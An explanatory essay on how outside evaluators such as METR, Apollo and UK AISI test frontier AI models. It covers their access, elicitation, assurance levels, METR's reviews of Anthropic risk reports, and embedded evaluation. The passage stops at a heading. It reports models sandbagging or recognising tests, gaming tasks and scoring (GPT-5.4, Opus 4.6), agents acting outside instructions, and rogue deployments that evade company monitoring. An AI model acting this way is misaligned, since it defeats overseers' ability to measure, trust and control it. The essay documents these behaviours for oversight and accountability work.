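# Third-party evaluators and the release of frontier AI models: credibility, independence and expertise

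## What outside evaluators do and where they enter a release decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models. Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for signs that a model might act against its developer's intentions.

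Outside evaluators' influence depends on when the company gives them access, what it shows them and whether they may talk about it afterwards. People often call these organisations gatekeepers. Strictly, a gatekeeper is a body whose approval, refusal or published judgement decides, or at least strongly shapes, whether a product reaches the market, and most evaluators have nothing like that authority.

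### From training run to release

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points. Company staff may use some of these internally long before any public release. As release approaches, the developer runs tests under its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure as two rounds of assessment. Staff first run a capability assessment to check whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone developing a biological or nuclear weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and runs a mitigation assessment to judge whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company writes up the results in a system card, the document that accompanies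 a release. Some companies also write a risk report, a longer argument about the risk their models pose and why they accept it. The company then makes the release decision, choosing to deploy the model, restrict it, delay it or keep it inside the company.

Outside evaluators can take part in either round. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave several groups early checkpoints of GPT-5, and they ran their own tests of hacking, laboratory planning and scheming (a model covertly working against its developers). With gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the worry was that a malicious user might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI tried that retraining itself. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to criticise its method instead. For GPT-5,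 it also had specialists work through biological scenarios they had devised and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

Outside evaluators' work informs the release decision, but the company makes it. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to build new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei left open a longer delay if the company's work on safety and security still falls short in January. Anthropic itself will judge whether that work is sufficient.

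Outside evaluators include nonprofits, companies and government institutes. METR, a donation-funded nonprofit, assesses whether AI agents could escape human control. Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests how well models can hack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture, a professional-services company, as an evaluator alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Who pays the private evaluators is a contested question with its own literature.

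### Four powers behind one word

An evaluator might have the power to advise a company privately, publish its findings, certify a model or its maker, or block a release. Evaluators today can advise, and they are gaining freedom to publish. Certification of frontier models is still mostly a proposal, and blocking has happened only through government action.

Outside advice can influence how a company tests a model. In the gpt-oss case, reviewers' comments changed the final retraining experiment, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. But OpenAI decided which to reject, and a company that receives advice privately does not have to disclose it.

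Publication gives an evaluator more leverage, since customers, journalists and regulators can hold the company to the findings, but how much more depends on the contract. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to submit their publications for the company's written approval. OpenAI says it uses this review to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published under it. The right of approval still allows OpenAI to block publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any such veto in October 2026 for a team of six METR evaluators working inside the company. More than a hundred signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want every evaluator working inside a company to have full editorial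 control, with time-limited redactions only for matters such as security, privacy and trade secrets.

To certify a model or company is to attest that it meets a recognised standard, and frontier AI lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. The closest is AEF-1, a set of terms that METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt. It covers the conditions under which an evaluator works but does not set a standard for the model to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists an accreditation scheme for auditors among the things to build, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

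The clearest case of blocking came in June 2026, when Anthropic took two new models offline days after unveiling them to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the administration allowed one of them back for a small group of users, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, but the same story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes the administration as dictating who gets access. The federal framework for testing models before release is voluntary, and the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House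 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A government's testing institute does not automatically share this power. UK AISI cannot even count on seeing new models. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the two companies might withhold theirs from it.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators get the same access as any customer. With that access, evaluators can learn how a finished product responds to ordinary users, but they can't tell whether a model that refuses to help with a dangerous virus is unable to help or was stopped by its safety training. If safety training stopped it, someone with a cleverer prompt may still get the answer.

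A version without safeguards removes the ambiguity. Developers call it a "helpful-only" model because it answers even harmful requests. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the companies' safety practices, argues that if an evaluator with deeper access than users will have fails to draw out a dangerous ability, that is better evidence that users will fail too. To judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, the evaluator also needs to be able to retrain the model, since the thief could. A helpful-only model cannot show whether the safeguards on the real product work, so OpenAI had its biology and cybersecurity testers try GPT-5 with and without them.

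Privileged access can make some tests less useful. An evaluator may want to know whether a company would notice a customer who splits a hacking project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. The tester then has to look like an ordinary customer because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment would spoil the test.

Outside evaluators can find problems earlier if they can test internal checkpoints. Until recently, external tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some risks, because a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, one of several cases in 2026 of AI agents acting outside their instructions. The incident arose at a much earlier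 stage of development than final-checkpoint tests cover. Apollo wants to become an evaluator with this kind of access, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing holds regardless.

Evaluators can also examine a company's records and question its staff. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Only this kind of access can show whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs a model, or whether staff followed the written procedure. But documents describe how a system should work, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and they may be a poor guide to how it holds up under stress. The company also chooses which documents to hand over, unless the evaluator has the right to search for others.

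### Getting a model to show what it can do

Even with good access, a test measures only the capabilities the tester manages to bring out. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and much of it depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never finish it in a simpler one.

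Evaluation results also depend on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model is allowed to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which AI agents attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest limit tried, so the result is a lower bound on what the agents can do.

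A low success rate can mislead for a related reason. If a model broke into a system on one attempt in fifty, at $20 an attempt, the expected cost of a success would be the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, 20 / 0.02, or $1,000. Saying that the model fails 98 percent of the time makes it sound safer than saying that a success costs about $1,000, though both describe the same result. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the cost per success where they can measure it.

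Evaluations can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

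Outside evaluators have less time and money than the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that their testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. One commenter under the AI Lab Watch post relayed a lab employee's complaint that external evaluators are slow and that the labs are "just far better" at elicitation. That is hearsay, and the view suits the labs, but the gap in resources makes it plausible. When a hurried evaluator finds nothing dangerous, the result is also weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a well-equipped one.

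The harder problem arises when a model can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators use a sample of the model's behaviour to predict how it will behave in ordinary use, which works only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A model that can tell them apart might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during tests.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by setting up a situation in which the model could see that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6 and 100 percent on the sandbagging tasks. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps, and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of those samples, against none in the comparison condition. Without the traces,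 Apollo would have had only the scores. OpenAI, which reports the result, treats it as a reason to be cautious about the good scores. That caution seems right, because a model's behavior when it suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks the situation is real.

### Audits and the four assurance levels

An evaluation can be limited to a model's behaviour, while an audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because an auditor who examines only the model can assess it correctly and still misjudge the danger.

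They give several ways this can happen. The auditor may find the flagship chatbot well controlled but never hear of a research model that staff run with much broader permissions. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit, which makes the findings out of date even though the model itself has not changed. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together. Or the public product may be secure while the weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where someone could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

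The same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust a given audit. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the cost figures very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints through an interface, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; some documents and key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
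| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
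| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit catches glaring faults but misses gaps between paperwork and practice, undisclosed training runs and anything else the company hides. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not lying and that their sample is representative.

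The upper levels no longer assume that the company is honest. An AAL-3 auditor could detect most concealment, including a large secret training run, by accounting for the company's computing power, but could still miss a sophisticated deception that corrupted the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even if the company cheats at every opportunity. The idea comes from arms control, and one proposed use is verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

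They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their support for audits is to be expected, since several of the 48 authors work at organisations that would carry out or promote them, including METR and Apollo. But the authors acknowledge that financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and they cite the collapse of Enron and Wirecard in accounting scandals as warnings.

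### From informal pilots to formal access

Even the access that AAL-1 calls for is recent. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in informal pilots. The blog AI Lab Watch reported in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, although many people in AI safety thought it had a standing arrangement. On its website, METR said of formal agreements, "We do not yet have such arrangements". The blog could find only one recent case of access before release, in which Google DeepMind shared models with UK AISI, leaving the models' safety training on. METR also stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

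Access then increased. The dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes partnerships on GPT-4o in August 2024, o1-preview that September and a series of OpenAI and Anthropic models through 2025. METR assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That September frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access, comparable to that of their own research staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

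## METR's reviews of company risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, and METR checked the argument, usually with evidence the public could not see. Readers have to take part of such a review on trust. But METR publishes its disagreements with Anthropic, how much each one matters and, for some reviews, what changed between drafts, so readers can judge METR by its record.

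### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Its argument relied largely on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

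METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in late October, when both models were already in public use. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions the assessment depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one such interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

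The checklist did expose a mistake. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out of the traces and act on it anyway, which makes the traces a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence, apparently new to the company, that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

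METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without putting it into words, and Anthropic's tests would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR grades its disagreements by their effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a supporting claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect it. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because the company answered some points in conversation and METR added new ones.

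### Judging what the company blacks out

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the pilot report. METR judged them on four criteria, which it used again in March 2026:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
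- **Materiality:** whether the missing text bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Materiality is probably the most useful of these to an outsider. If a redaction is immaterial, a reader can follow the dispute between METR and the company without seeing the redacted text.

In the pilot, Anthropic had removed technical details about how it trains its models and how they differ across generations. METR thought this reasonable but recommended that the company summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic did not publish the estimate itself, and METR could not verify it directly.

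METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a similar report on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, four of which Anthropic labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. METR judged that disclosing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

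The criteria apply only to text that a company writes and then redacts. Anthropic also shared information with METR in private messages but did not include it in any version of the report, and METR did not assess whether it should have. A company could therefore avoid criticism of its redactions by writing less in the report.

### Two reviews of Opus 4.6

In the March report, Anthropic again argued that the risk of the model's misaligned actions causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR saw the five hidden passages and another internal draft critique, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. One answer concerned an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic admitted that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried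 about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections. It thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour, partly because Opus 4.6 could have recognised that the scenarios were artificial. METR had already found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its time-horizon tests, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. It also objected that Anthropic had offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

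METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and six days later the company returned a revised report. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic hadn't specified, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. On March 12 METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the company had left out at first.

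METR acknowledged that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might rapidly speed up work on more powerful AI, or on weapons. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

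METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low. The survey's title and wording may also have biased people towards low answers. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

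Five of the 16 survey participants did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them individually, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated in its March review that all five had changed their answers. The later review drew on a non-public supplement with the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. During that review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the true result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one blank. The second review of the same evidence corrected both METR's and Anthropic's accounts, but only because Anthropic volunteered the fact.

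METR wrote two versions of this review as well. The original covers the risk report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as METR expected. It therefore drops one significant issue and one minor one but keeps the other criticisms of the survey. METR published both versions on May 8 and recommended the original to readers. Had it published only the updated version, the miscount would have been much easier to overlook.

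METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the model had been public for months with no credible report of it automating a key field. If METR had needed to rely only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. So if METR had reviewed the same report before release, it might well have objected, or at least demanded much more evidence. METR does test some models before release, and METR's *Updates* lists such evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But METR's reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 all came too late to affect the launches.

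### Four companies at once

Each of these reviews started from an argument that a company had chosen to make. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR instead made its own assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of February and March, including their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about the models' capabilities and how staff used and monitored them.

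METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies' monitoring was therefore not good enough to rule out a small rogue deployment. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

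The four companies could not veto the report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information. They could also have non-public details removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned such redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far, but METR wrote in the pilot report that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

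### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

In its May review of Anthropic's survey, METR had also objected that the company ruled out only full automation, because progress could still accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people just set the direction. From August to October 2026, a METR team set out to measure how much AI was already accelerating progress.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

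METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as the company developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

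Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the topics it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

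Two weeks earlier METR had published a much more limited review with no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Deeper access seems to have limited what METR could publish, since an evaluator who sees a company's most valuable research data learns more but can repeat less of it.

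The access did allow METR to check Anthropic's public wording against its private view. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement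 is directly relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, and outsiders could hardly have raised it from the public text.

The 80 percent figure soon met a challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too. He uses a model in which

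progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. Some of the acceleration that seems due to AI would then come from the extra computing power, and Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half. METR had said it was confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli could challenge the estimate because METR had published it with some of its reasoning, but he could not test his alternative against the data Anthropic withheld.

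### Whether the record earns trust

The best evidence for METR's credibility is that it published unwelcome findings when Anthropic could have blocked them. Anthropic held a veto over the March and May reviews and the lighter one in October, and METR disclosed this each time. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had kept either from appearing. The Frontier Risk Report was weaker in this respect, because a company could have dropped out without anyone knowing.

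METR has never told Anthropic that its conclusion about risk was wrong. In every review of Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, it found flaws in the argument but agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right each time, but a reviewer's agreement is informative only if the reviewer would have objected had the risk been high, and that has not yet been tested. METR's grading system can also understate a report's flaws, because an issue counts as critical only if it threatens the conclusion. In the May review, METR considered the report inadequate but marked no issues as critical, because outside evidence supported the conclusion.

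Publishing the method helps where readers can follow it. Readers don't need to trust METR to see why a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50 percent" can't establish a very low risk. They have to take much more of the November estimate on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She argued that companies rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. An honest evaluator can therefore still be wrong, and the error is harder for others to find when the evidence is hidden.

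METR also depends on the companies for access. It admitted that it sometimes left unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report when they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. One reader commented beneath METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." In November, METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Readers can use these disclosures to see where to be suspicious, but METR still depends on the companies.

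A company that dislikes this kind of scrutiny could choose a more lenient reviewer and still advertise an independent review. Few customers or politicians would know the difference. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic decides whom to invite. The danger is greatest when a model is risky and a delay would be expensive, because the company then has the most to gain from a lenient review.

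The best reply is that METR's published record makes a lenient reviewer easier to spot. A new reviewer who listed no specific disagreements, showed no earlier draft and said nothing about redactions would compare badly with the reviews from 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic would have to explain why it had switched. I think this reply works for a company whose reports METR has already publicly reviewed.

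It is weaker for a developer that has never undergone such a review, since nobody can compare the lenient review with an earlier one.

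## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR wrote most of its reviews from outside Anthropic, using documents and answers that the company chose to send. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. This is the first step of a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, but the later steps need agreement among companies and then among governments. Amodei called the evaluators' access the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

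He compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. The comparison describes their access better than their authority. Bank supervisors are public officials, and a bank that dislikes their questions can't ask them to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the US statutes behind on-site inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

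Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea. Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI implemented their pledges quite differently.

### Why testing the final model comes too late

Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model used inside a company might start a rogue deployment or corrupt its successor by interfering with the successor's training. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model might be testing that corrupted successor.

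Apollo also thinks that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, and no test of a model would reveal that the company monitors only half of the model's internal uses. Evaluators inside the company may be able to read records of the model's ordinary work, which are better evidence of how it behaves than a staged scenario that it might recognise as a test.

Release testing is still useful. A model that could help someone outside the company make a pathogen is most dangerous once outsiders can use it, so evaluators should test the version that will be released. Apollo's argument is strongest for loss of control, because the company itself may be harmed first.

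Two earlier visits give some idea of what embedding can achieve. In March 2026, as Charnock and colleagues recount, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI. They had six days on site, and could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

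### What evaluators asked for

Before either company announced its full programme, evaluators and researchers had written down what employee-like access ought to mean. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, with five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** No AI company should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
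- **Variety.** A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, their access and their terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- **Protection.** The company should not be able to punish an unflattering finding, for example with a lawsuit or by cutting off funds.
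- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and be able to talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did people who work at METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all in a personal capacity.

OpenAI published its own expectations four days later, naming four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers have long allowed this time, because announcing a vulnerability before it is fixed helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding concerns a company's conduct. Revealing that a company ignored its own safety policy doesn't help attackers, so the delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

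Apollo Research's principles, which it calls a minimal starting point, followed on September 30. Apollo wants embedded evaluators to start from the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report on them publicly. It also warned that evaluators might get too little access or too few resources, and that their findings might have little influence.

### Anthropic opens its systems to METR

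Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a commercial firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 18, 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so its commercial ties will need monitoring.

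On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the material instead and share their reasoned conclusions.

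Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is close to the standard in the forum's letter, which compares evaluators with employees who do the same kind of job. METR can easily check the comparison by asking what members of that team can open.

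Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions but kept some control over the evidence METR can publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR did most of its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed before this announcement. In that assessment, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

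Access does not make an evaluator competent, either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Other evaluators can't easily repeat a test that depends on six people's view of confidential systems.

### OpenAI divides the work among four groups

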